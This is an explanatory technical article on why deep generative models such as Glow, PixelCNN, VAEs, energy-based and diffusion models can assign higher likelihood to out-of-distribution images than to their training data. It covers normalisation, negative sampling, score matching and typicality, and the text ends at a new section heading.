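# How generative models behave far from their training data: density, support and out-of-distribution detection

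## Density, support, and the finding that started the debate

A generative model learns a probability distribution from examples, such as photographs or sentences, and can then produce new examples that resemble them. Many generative models can also compute how probable any given input is under the learned distribution. An input from the same distribution as the training data (an in-distribution input) should score high, and an input from a different distribution (an out-of-distribution, or OOD, input) should score low, so the score could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Engineers would like such a test in fields like medicine, where a system can fail on unfamiliar inputs without any outward sign. But *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) reported that several kinds of model gave higher scores to pictures of house numbers than to the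 photographs of animals and vehicles used to train them. Researchers still disagree about why.

### Density, mass and support on a line

The support of a distribution is the set of values it can produce, regardless of how often. If a sensor's readings are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the support is the interval from 0 to 10. Probability mass is the chance that a reading lands in a given region, so the stretch from 0 to 5 has mass 0.5. Density is mass per unit of length, or per unit of volume in higher dimensions. Here it is 0.1 everywhere on the support and 0 elsewhere. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1 and depends on the units. Switching from centimetres to millimetres divides every density by ten but leaves every mass unchanged.

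Now suppose a neural network has to represent this distribution. A network can easily output some non-negative height $\tilde p(x)$ at each point, but heights only make a density if the total area under them is 1. The remedy is to divide by that area:

$$p(x) = \frac{\tilde p(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int \tilde p(x')\,dx'$$

$Z$ is the normalising constant, also called the partition function. Suppose the network outputs height 1 between 0 and 10, height 10 on a sliver from 20 to 20.001, and 0 everywhere else. Then $Z$ is 10 + 0.01 = 10.01. Dividing by $Z$ gives a density of about 0.1 across the sensor's real range and about 1 on the sliver.

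So the model gives a reading of 20.0005, which the sensor cannot produce, ten times the density of any genuine reading. But the sliver is so thin that it holds only about a thousandth of the probability mass, so the model would generate a reading there about once in a thousand draws. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same one-dimensional picture to introduce its account of what happens with images.

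The likelihood of an input is the density or probability that a trained model assigns to it. For anything the size of an image, this number is extremely large or small, so people report its logarithm. The natural logarithm gives a value in nats. Image researchers more often use bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the input. Because of the negative sign, *lower* bits per dimension means *higher* likelihood.

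A detector needs a threshold as well as a score, and every threshold trades missed detections against false alarms. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for physicists, describes the standard way to show this trade-off, the ROC curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the sensor example, a detector that uses the model's likelihood has an AUROC of 1 if the strange readings fall around 15, where the model's density is 0. If they fall on the sliver, the AUROC is 0, because every strange reading then looks more normal than every genuine one. An AUROC below 0.5 indicates a likelihood reversal, which the literature usually calls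 the "likelihood paradox".

### How different models represent a distribution

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a model that has a density, adjusts the network's parameters to make the average log-likelihood of the training examples as high as possible. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the model's, a measure of mismatch that becomes infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where the data have mass. Maximum likelihood is difficult because it requires $Z$, which for images is an integral over every possible image. Nobody can compute this integral directly, and the main families of generative model differ largely in how they avoid having to.

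Autoregressive models break an input into a sequence, pixel by pixel or word by word, and predict a distribution for each element from the ones before it. Each distribution sums to 1 by construction, so their product does too, and the likelihood is exact. PixelCNN works this way for images, as do most large language models for text.

A normalising flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns a data point $x$ into a point $z = f(x)$ in a space where the density is simple, usually a Gaussian. Its likelihood is also exact, and follows from the change-of-variables formula:

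$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term, the volume term, corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. Glow, the main model in the 2018 study, is a normalising flow.

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) pair an encoder, which compresses an input into a short code, with a decoder, which produces inputs from codes. Computing the exact likelihood of an input would require summing over all codes, so training maximises a lower bound on it. Detection experiments use either this bound or a sampled estimate of the likelihood.

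An energy-based model outputs a single number, the energy $E(x)$, for each input $x$, and defines the density as $e^{-E(x)}/Z$, so low energy means high density. The normalizing constant $Z$ is unknown, so the likelihood can't be computed. But $Z$ is the same for every input, so the energy alone is enough to rank inputs by density.

Diffusion models learn to undo the gradual addition of noise. The network estimates the gradient of the log density at each noise level, and $Z$ drops out of that gradient. Flow-matching models learn a velocity field that carries random noise to data along smooth paths. Both yield a density, but computing it requires numerical integration. This is possible for a diffusion model because it has an equivalent continuous flow, as Kamkari and colleagues explain. For flow matching, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trace an input back to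 its noise point and add up how much the field expands or contracts along the way.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the exception because they provide no density that can be readily evaluated. A GAN's generator turns noise into samples, and a second network, which learns to separate those samples from real data, supplies the training signal. *Generative AI Meets 6G and Beyond* (2025) describes this as modelling the sampling process directly, which avoids normalisation.

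### Bishop's proposal

Using density to flag unfamiliar inputs is an older idea than most of these models. Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) addresses the concern that a company may be unable to show that a trained network will stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs, ones that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of error, and tested a quantitative measure of novelty on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. The resulting rule is to fit a density model to the training inputs, pick a threshold, and distrust the network's output on any input whose density falls below it. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes a common way to choose the threshold, so that, say, 95% of the probability mass lies in the region where the density is above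 it.

The rule is attractive because a classifier can be highly confident when it is wrong, and rotating a handwritten digit can be enough to cause this. A separate density model was expected to catch inputs for which the classifier had seen too few similar examples, and participants in a panel discussion at a machine-learning workshop were still recommending this approach in 2017. The rule flags only inputs with low density. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) wrote that they knew of no earlier method that treated abnormally *high* density as suspicious.

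### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, set out to check Bishop's rule on the deep generative models of their day. They trained a Glow model on each of several standard image collections and then scored images from collections it had never seen. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten categories, such as frogs, horses and trucks. SVHN contains house numbers cropped from Google Street View, at the same size of 32 by 32 pixels. FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits) are both greyscale, at 28 by 28. These are the average scores, with two artificial kinds of image added for comparison:

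| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension (lower = more likely) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test set | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform grey image | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test set | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.833 |
| FashionMNIST | All-black image | 0.339 |
| FashionMNIST | Random pixels | 8.686 |

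A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a gap of about one bit per dimension comes to some 3,300 bits for a whole image. The density of a typical house number was therefore roughly 2 to the power 3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Overfitting doesn't explain the gap, because the CIFAR-10 *training* images scored 3.386 bits per dimension, barely better than the test images and still about a bit worse than the house numbers. A few odd images don't explain it either, since the histograms show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood.

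Random pixels got very low likelihoods, so Bishop's rule would easily catch noise. But the rule fails on images simpler than the training data, and the simplest possible image, a single flat colour, got the highest likelihood of all.

The same thing happened with other datasets. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the portraits. Under a Glow trained on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, the likelihood of SVHN was much higher than that of ImageNet, and the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100 were slightly higher. A PixelCNN and a VAE also showed the reversal, both for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and for FashionMNIST against MNIST. These models compute likelihoods in different ways, so a quirk of Glow's architecture could not by itself account for all the results. The group left out GANs because evaluating their likelihood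 was an open problem.

The effect depends on which dataset the model is trained on. When Glow was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 images got the lower likelihood, as Bishop's rule requires. Training on MNIST and testing on FashionMNIST also gave the expected order. A benchmark that included only pairs like these would have made likelihood look like an excellent detector.

Stopping training early does not fix the reversal, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Other groups found the reversal at about the same time; Choi and Jang, for instance, independently reported it for Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) later confirmed it and noted a benefit, because a model that gives high likelihood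 to images from other datasets can also compress them well.

### Narrow data inside wide data

To find a cause, Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's log-likelihood into the two terms of the change-of-variables formula. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as hoped, but the volume term was much higher for SVHN and outweighed that difference. To test whether the volume term was responsible, they built a constant-volume version of Glow. They replaced the layers that rescale their inputs with layers that only shift them, which makes the volume term the same for every image. The reversal persisted in this constant-volume flow, so it can occur without the volume term's influence, whatever that term contributes in ordinary Glow.

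The constant-volume flow is also simple enough to analyse on paper. Write $q$ for the OOD distribution and $p^*$ for the training distribution, and approximate the model's log density by a quadratic around a point $x_0$. If both distributions have their mean at $x_0$, the difference in average log-likelihood becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

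where $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariances of the two data sets and $\nabla^2$ measures the curvature of the log density. For this flow the curvature is negative: the log density bends downwards away from $x_0$. If the OOD data also vary less than the training data, the product of the two negatives is positive and the OOD data win.

A plain Gaussian shows the same effect without any approximation. If a model has variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, data with the same mean but half the variance will have a higher average log-likelihood than the model's own samples, because they lie closer to the peak. The difference is a quarter of a nat per dimension, or 768 nats in total.

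SVHN and CIFAR-10 fit this description. Their average pixel values are similar, and SVHN varies less in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2, and 53.6 against 68.1, summed over pixel positions). Putting these numbers in gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right] \geq 0$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian and the $\alpha$s depend on the network's weights. Since squares cannot be negative, the weights affect the size of the gap but never its sign. This fits the failure of ensembles and early stopping, and it explains the asymmetry as well, because swapping the data sets flips the sign. In the group's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They also tested a consequence of the idea: shrinking the variance of images by fading them towards mid-grey should raise their likelihood, and it did, for CIFAR-10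 and SVHN alike.

This calculation explains the direction of the effect well, but it is rough. The quadratic approximation is accurate only near $x_0$, whereas real images lie far from the average image. The calculation also treats pixels as uncorrelated, which is badly wrong for photographs. It strictly covers only the constant-volume flow, so the reversals in ordinary Glow, PixelCNN and the VAE still have no derivation. Nalisnick and colleagues called the approximation crude. They suspected that the models capture low-level statistics at the expense of what the images depict, and they left open whether the problem came from the models or from high-dimensional likelihoods in general.

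### High likelihood, no samples

In their 2019 follow-up, Nalisnick and colleagues stress that the CIFAR-10 model never generates anything resembling SVHN's house numbers, which suggests that it did not simply learn the wrong distribution. They also note that nobody has seen the FashionMNIST model generate the all-black image, even though that image has the highest density of any input they tested. Kamkari and colleagues report that a flow trained on FashionMNIST assigns notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to OOD images.

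These results are consistent because a region can have very high density but very little mass, like the sliver on the sensor's line. Similarly, a high-dimensional Gaussian has its highest density at the center, but almost all of its mass lies in a shell well away from it, called the typical set. However, samples can't prove that a model never generates house numbers. They can only put an upper limit on the mass in that region. If none of 10,000 samples looks like a house number, the mass there is probably below about 0.03%, but it need not be zero.

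The reversal also appears in newer kinds of model. With log-likelihood as the score, the 2026 flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues reaches an AUROC of only 0.105 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Why does a model that generates convincing photographs give a higher density to images it almost never generates? The answer affects how one might choose to recognise unfamiliar inputs. One could keep modelling the density and try to repair it or interpret it differently, model only the support and check whether an input is possible at all, or try to model both.

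## Why training says little about regions far from the data

Maximum likelihood training evaluates a model's density only at the training examples. The density far from those examples still affects the result, because the total probability mass is 1 and any mass outside the data region reduces the mass inside it. This normalization constraint is the only part of the objective that limits the density where there is no data. The constraint is weak, and for some kinds of image it has almost no effect.

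### The price of misplaced mass

Start with a good model of photographs, with density $p(x)$, and spoil it by moving a fraction $a$ of its mass to some other distribution $q$, such as random pixels. At any photograph $x$, the new log-likelihood satisfies

$$\ln\big[(1-a)\,p(x) + a\,q(x)\big] \;\geq\; \ln p(x) + \ln(1-a)$$

so the damage is at most $-\ln(1-a)$ nats per photograph. Moving half of the mass costs 0.69 nats, moving 99% costs 4.6, and moving 99.9% costs 6.9.

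Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, work through the 99% case with white noise as $q$, and credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre. The spoiled model generates noise 99 times out of 100, yet its log-likelihood falls by at most 4.6 nats. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.002 bits per dimension, which would change Glow's test score from 3.464 to 3.466. By comparison, the log-likelihoods of different models on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats. An image's log-likelihood grows roughly in proportion to its number of pixels, while the penalty for misplaced mass stays the same.

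The same construction can also make samples look better with little change in likelihood. If $q$ is a lookup table of training images with a little invisible noise added, 99% of the samples look like real photographs, and the likelihood again changes by at most 4.6 nats. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and the look of samples are largely independent. They add that the mixture of a good model and noise would still be good at tasks like filling in missing pixels. The good component assigns a much higher probability to the visible part of a real photograph than the noise component does, so the noise has almost no influence on the answer.

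Maximum likelihood penalizes a model far more for giving a real photograph almost no density than for giving density to empty space, because the first penalty has no limit. Theis and colleagues illustrate the result by fitting a single Gaussian to data that come in several clusters. Maximum likelihood produces a broad Gaussian that covers every cluster and a lot of empty space. Two other training criteria produce a narrow Gaussian that fits one cluster well and misses the rest.

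A general bound connects misplaced mass to the total error of a model. Let $p^*$ be the data distribution, $S$ its support, and $M$ the mass that the model puts on $S$. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p) = -\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\ln \frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)}\right] \;\geq\; -\ln \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{p^*(x)}\right] = -\ln \int_S p(x)\,dx = -\ln M$$

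A model within 0.01 nats of the data distribution must therefore keep at least 99% of its mass on the support. This guaranteed minimum falls to 37% at 1 nat and to about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ at 50 nats.

Image models are much further than 1 nat from the data distribution. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (Yu, OuYang and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores on ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, including 3.57 bits per dimension for PixelCNN and 3.40 or better for a diffusion model called VDM. With 12,288 values per picture, the difference is about 1,450 nats. PixelCNN must be at least that far from the data distribution, since VDM's distance can't be less than zero. Most of the gap may well come from errors in how PixelCNN spreads mass among realistic pictures, but the likelihood score doesn't distinguish those errors from mass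 placed on unrealistic ones.

### How empty space comes to dominate the normalising constant

Suppose every input value runs from 0 to 1, and the data fill a box that covers a tenth of the range in each of $D$ dimensions. Give the model an energy of 0 inside the box and a constant energy $E$ everywhere outside it. The normalising constant is then

$$Z = 10^{-D} + \left(1 - 10^{-D}\right)e^{-E}$$

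where the box contributes the first term and the outside contributes the rest. Setting the two contributions equal gives $E = \ln(10^D - 1)$. If the energy outside is any lower than this, most of the mass lies where there are no data.

| Dimensions | Share of the volume inside the box | Energy gap that leaves half of the mass outside | Energy gap that leaves 1% outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.2 nats | 6.8 nats |
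| 10 | one part in 10 billion | 23.0 nats | 27.6 nats |
| 3,072 | $10^{-3072}$ | 7,074 nats | 7,078 nats |

In one dimension, a fairly shallow energy is good enough. In 3,072 dimensions, the region outside the box is so large that the network has to make the energy there more than 7,000 nats higher than inside, even though it has no training examples from that region. A gap of 7,069 nats leaves 99% of the mass outside the box and a gap of 7,078 nats leaves 1%, so an error of just over a tenth of a percent in the gap can move nearly all the mass into or out of the box.

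Because total probability must equal 1, any properly normalised model that fits photographs at 3.5 bits per dimension must give random pixels a lower log-likelihood on average. A CIFAR-sized image has 3072 values with 256 possible levels each, so there are $256^{3072}$ possible images. If a model gave random images fewer than 8 bits per dimension on average, the total probability would exceed 1. Glow gives random pixels 15.773 bits per dimension, well above this minimum.

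The limit is lower for a narrower collection of images. If the collection consists of $N$ equally likely images, the average score must be at least $\log_2 N$ bits per image. This limit is high for random pixels but zero for one particular flat grey image, where $N$ is 1. This matches the ranking that Nalisnick and colleagues found, with noise at the bottom and flat images at the top. Normalisation forces a model to score noise poorly but allows it to score a few simple images well, because they take up almost none of the total probability.

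### Negative samples in energy-based training

Energy-based models show most directly how training enforces the budget, because their architecture does nothing to guarantee it. The log-likelihood of an input is $-E_\theta(x) - \ln Z_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. Differentiating the second part gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ln Z_\theta = \frac{1}{Z_\theta}\int -\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\,e^{-E_\theta(x)}\,dx = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x')\big]$$

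because $e^{-E_\theta(x)}/Z_\theta$ is the model's own density. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\big]$$

Following this gradient lowers the energy at the training examples and raises it at points drawn from the model, known as negative samples. When the model matches the data, the two terms cancel and training stops. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) uses this gradient to train an autoencoder whose reconstruction error is the energy.

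With perfect sampling, the correction is self-regulating. If a third of the model's mass sits in some empty region, a third of the negative samples land there and push the energy up. But nobody can draw perfect samples from an energy function over images. The usual substitute is a Markov chain called Langevin sampling, which repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy and adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon_t$:

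$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla_x E_\theta(x_t) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\epsilon_t$$

The chain eventually produces samples from the model, but it can take thousands of steps, and training needs fresh samples at every update.

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, introduced contrastive divergence, which needs much less computation. It starts each chain at a training example and stops it after a few steps, sometimes only one. The negative samples are therefore informative about the data's immediate surroundings, but they never get far from the data. If the model has a mode (a local peak of density) a long way from the data, no chain reaches it, so training doesn't raise its energy. Yoon and colleagues show this happening in two dimensions. They trained a model on data from eight Gaussian clusters, and it developed a false mode in the space between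 them, where the negative samples didn't reach. They note that Hinton had already acknowledged this possibility in the original paper. Contrastive divergence also generally gives biased estimates, even with unlimited data, as Hyvärinen (2005) emphasises in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*.

One alternative is to continue the chains from one update to the next. In the same eight-cluster test, Yoon and colleagues found that these persistent chains became correlated and covered only some of the clusters at a time, which made the density estimate oscillate. Restarting a small share of the chains from random noise, typically 5%, spread the samples out properly, but the density was still wrong. They attribute this to an effect that Nijkamp and colleagues had described. When short chains start from noise, the energy function only has to move the noise towards the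 data within the allotted number of steps, which it can do without representing the correct density.

Kim and Ye (2022) examined this in *Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models*, using an example small enough to check exactly. Their data came in equal parts from two narrow Gaussians on a line, centred at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chains started at random points between −1 and 1 and ran for 40 steps. At the end of training, the samples from these chains matched the data, with two narrow peaks of equal height, but the model's density had two wide peaks, one much lower than the other. A good part of the empty region had a higher density than half of the data's support. Keeping a buffer of old samples as starting points, a common practice, produced essentially the mirror image of this incorrect density.

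Kim and Ye then replaced the chains with a Riemann sum, which adds up the model's density at a fine grid of points across the whole interval. The same kind of network, trained on the same data, now learned the right density, so the negative samples had caused the earlier error.

They attribute the uneven peaks to chains that rarely cross from one mode to another. Each chain moves uphill in density from its starting point to a nearby peak. Half the chains start on the left and half on the right, so each peak gets half the samples, regardless of its height. The samples therefore match the data and the two terms of the gradient cancel, so training stops even though the learned density is wrong.

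The excess width arises because researchers commonly make the downhill step in the Langevin formula much too large for the noise, so that short chains converge faster. If the ratio of step size to noise scale is $\rho$ times the correct one, the chain samples from a density proportional to $e^{-\rho E}$, a sharpened version of the model. Training then matches this sharpened density to the data density $p^*$, which makes the model's own density proportional to $p^*(x)^{1/\rho}$. In the experiment $\rho$ was 10, so a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 would widen to about 0.16. For images $\rho$ can be larger. It was 200 in the standard method that Kim and Ye used for comparison on FashionMNIST, where a difference of 2,000 nats in the data's log density would shrink to 10 in the model's. The derivation assumes that the chains converge, and short chains don't, so these figures are only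 a rough guide to the size of the effect.

One geometric argument for high dimensions starts from the fact that a random vector with independent, identically distributed components almost always has a length close to one particular value. For points drawn uniformly from a cube with sides running from −1 to 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the length is about 32 with a standard deviation of about 0.26, although lengths up to 55 are possible. Chains that start at such points therefore all begin in a thin shell. The model needs a downhill path in energy from the shell to the data, but training does not constrain the density it assigns elsewhere.

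The shell must contain almost all of the cube's volume, because almost every uniformly drawn point lands in it. Kim and Ye are therefore wrong to describe it as a vanishingly small part of the space. The chains miss only a small volume, but it includes unusually simple images. A flat mid-grey image, for example, has a length of 0 in these coordinates, so no chain will start near it. The argument still explains how simple images can escape correction, but it does not show that most of the space does.

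The Riemann sum does not work for images, because a uniformly drawn point almost never lands in the region where the model has its mass. In the box example, the chance is $10^{-3072}$. Kim and Ye instead compute the sum over points spread evenly across the model's high-density region. On FashionMNIST, at a threshold with a 95% true-positive rate, this cut the false-positive rate against MNIST digits from 98% to 2%, and against flat images from 20% to 1%. The MNIST figure is not a fair test of unfamiliar inputs, because they chose their models by performance on validation images from MNIST and KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters. On NotMNIST, a set of letters not used in that choice, the rate fell from 12% to 7%. This improvement is evidence that poor negative samples cause at least part of the overestimated density in these models.

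### Training without the normalising constant

Other methods avoid $Z$ altogether. Score matching, which Hyvärinen introduced, fits the score, meaning the gradient of the log density with respect to the input, which does not depend on $Z$. The objective is

$$J(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int p^*(x)\,\big\|\nabla_x \ln p_\theta(x) - \nabla_x \ln p^*(x)\big\|^2\,dx$$

This appears to require the score of the unknown data distribution, but Hyvärinen used integration by parts to remove it. What remains is an average over training examples of the model's own derivatives:

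$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \ln p_\theta(x)}{\partial x_i^2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial \ln p_\theta(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!2}\right] + \text{const.}$$

The second-derivative term partly substitutes for normalisation. It rewards a log density that curves sharply downwards around each training example, which prevents the model from flattening out. But every term is an average over the data, so errors where there is no data have no weight. Hyvärinen's proof that score matching finds the right answer assumes that the density is positive everywhere. Under that assumption, adding up the slopes along paths between points recovers the log density up to a single constant. If empty space separates two clusters, no such path connects them, and each cluster has its own unknown constant. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) says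 that score matching is therefore ["equally happy with any reweighting of the components"]. As a workaround, it suggests finding the clusters first, fitting each one separately, and weighting them by their number of examples.

Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, measured the score-matching error of a model that put 99.9% of its mass where there were no data. The data came from a single Gaussian, and the model was a mixture of that Gaussian and a distant one. The error was only 0.0000016. Under maximum likelihood, the same mistake would add 6.9 nats to the loss, which is small for an image but too large to miss in one-dimensional data. The score-matching error was also close to zero when the data contained both clusters and the model had only their proportions wrong. Wenliang and Kanagawa add that such a model may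 still be suitable for tasks that need only local gradients, such as denoising.

In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) train a classifier to tell the data from artificial noise with a known density. The best possible classifier gives the ratio of the data density to the noise density at each point, and multiplying this ratio by the noise density gives the data density. The method learns the normalising constant as another parameter, which maximum likelihood could not do because the likelihood would grow without limit as that parameter increased.

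Noise-contrastive estimation uses points away from the data, but only where the noise falls. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give an extreme example, with data on the positive half of a line and noise on the negative half, where the data's density cannot be inferred. They also warn that if the noise is too unlike the data, the classifier can separate the two without learning much about the data's structure. *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* later proved that badly chosen noise makes the loss surface flat, so the gradient gives the optimiser little guidance. If the data are photographs and the noise is Gaussian, an image of a house number resembles neither, and the objective barely constrains the density the model assigns to it.

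### What noise at many scales adds

Diffusion models also use score matching, but they apply it to data with many levels of added noise. High noise makes separate clusters spread out and overlap, which fills the empty space that caused the trouble. Each cluster's share of the data stays the same as the noise increases, so a network can learn these shares at a noise level where they affect the score.

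Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, analyse when diffusion training recovers the weights of a mixture. They compare two mixtures of the same components, one weighted 50–50 and the other 80–20. Without noise, the scores differ only in a region with almost no data, but at intermediate noise levels they differ where there are plenty of examples. The group defines a sensitivity index, the smallest ratio of the diffusion training loss to the squared error in the weights, so the squared error is at most the loss divided by the index. For Gaussian mixtures they prove a lower bound on the index in any number of dimensions, which means that a low loss implies nearly correct weights. The result depends on the noise schedule, and a poor schedule can make the model give some clusters too much weight. Theory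 in this area still has gaps. According to *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026), earlier proofs had covered unknown cluster positions or unknown weights, but not both at once.

Dennehy and colleagues' result concerns the samples a diffusion model produces by passing through all the noise levels in turn, not the density at the final, noise-free level. OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, report that energies trained with score matching at many noise levels can still misrepresent the proportions of separate clusters. They add a classification task in which the model must identify the noise level a noisy example came from. The answer depends on the densities themselves and not only on their slopes, so it reflects the proportions.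 They prove that only the true densities minimize the combined objective.

Training can compare the density at neighbouring points with the same noise level, as score matching does, or at the same point with different noise levels, as noise-contrastive estimation does. Yu and colleagues explain why neither kind of comparison is enough alone. To relate two distant images, the comparisons have to form a chain from one to the other. The chain crosses the gap between clusters if it moves only through space, and it passes through combinations of image and noise level that hardly ever occur in training if it moves only through noise levels. If both change together, the chain can stay where there are training examples.

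To test this, they built a distribution with a known density by placing a narrow Gaussian around each of 100 handwritten digits from MNIST. The true density has an average negative log-likelihood of about −688 nats. Ordinary score matching at many noise levels reached −536, and comparison across noise levels alone reached −607. Their joint method reached −681, and dual score matching, an earlier method that also combines both kinds of comparison, reached −684.

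These are large improvements, but under the bound on misplaced mass, a gap of 4 nats is still compatible with a model that keeps only about 2% of its mass near the data. The scores also depend on an estimate of $Z$ from sampled points, and that estimate would miss any mass in regions the points never reached.

Score-based training seems to learn where the data lie more easily than how densely they lie there. *When Scores Learn Geometry* proves that, as the noise level $\sigma$ shrinks, the score's information about the surface containing the data is stronger than its information about the distribution along that surface by a factor of order $1/\sigma^2$, or 10,000 when $\sigma$ is 0.01. A network with a small error in its score could therefore get the support almost right but the density on it badly wrong.

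Adding noise spreads the training images widely through the space at high noise levels, but at the lowest levels they remain almost identical to the originals. To compute the density of an image of a house number, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 starts at the lowest noise level and works upwards. The first part of the calculation therefore takes place where the network had no training examples, and the result depends on how the network extrapolates.

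### Misplaced mass versus high density on almost no mass

A model can fail far from its training data by putting a lot of mass there, so that many of its samples land in the far region even though the density at each point may be low. It can also assign a very high density to a part of that region too small to hold much mass, like the sliver on the sensor's line. Its samples then almost never land there, but a test point in that part still gets a very high likelihood.

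The mixture with 99% noise is a case of misplaced mass: almost all its samples are useless, but it still works well as a detector. The noise component spreads its mass over every possible image, so each noise image gets about 8 bits per dimension, while photographs stay at 3.466. A typical noise image therefore has a density about $2^{13{,}900}$ times *lower* than a typical photograph, and Bishop's rule would easily detect it.

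The opposite case can be shown with images in which every value is one of two neighbouring shades of mid-grey. There are $2^{3072}$ of these images, and they all look flat to the eye. If we move one millionth of a good photograph model's mass to them, in equal shares, each scores about 1.01 bits per dimension. That is 1 bit per value to specify the image, plus 20 bits in total for the factor of a million. Photographs score 3.464, so each grey image now has a density more than $2^{7{,}500}$ times that of a typical photograph. The change raises the training loss by 0.000001 nats per photograph, or 0.05 nats over all 50,000 training images. On average, only one sample in a million would be one of these grey images.

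Better negative samples would not fix this, because samples appear in proportion to mass. Even a perfect sampler would produce the grey images once in a million draws, so they would affect the energy just as weakly. Yoon and colleagues argue that successful sampling covers all the high-density regions of a model, and so exposes any outlier to which the model gives too much density. That holds if the outliers also carry a fair amount of mass.

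The house numbers could fit the same description. At Glow's score of 2.389 bits per dimension, a millionth of the probability mass could cover about $2^{7{,}300}$ different images. Whether that is enough for every image resembling a house number depends on how varied such images are. Glow's samples contain no house numbers, which suggests that it is enough. This is good evidence because a normalising flow samples exactly from its own density. Samples from an energy-based model are weaker evidence. In Kim and Ye's experiment, the short chains produced perfect samples from a model whose density was wrong, so the samples could not have ruled out misplaced mass.

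This arithmetic shows that the training objective does almost nothing to prevent unfamiliar images from getting a high density, but it doesn't predict which ones will. Something more systematic than chance must be setting the density far from the data. If that density were an accident of each training run, separately trained models should disagree about it, and averaging them should shrink the gap in density between house numbers and photographs. But when Nalisnick and colleagues averaged five Glow models, the gap hardly changed.

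## The view that density is the wrong quantity to threshold

Ranking house numbers above photographs may not be an error. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs might itself give a flat grey image or a house number a higher density than a typical photograph. Bishop's rule would then fail even with a perfect model.

### The densest point and the typical point

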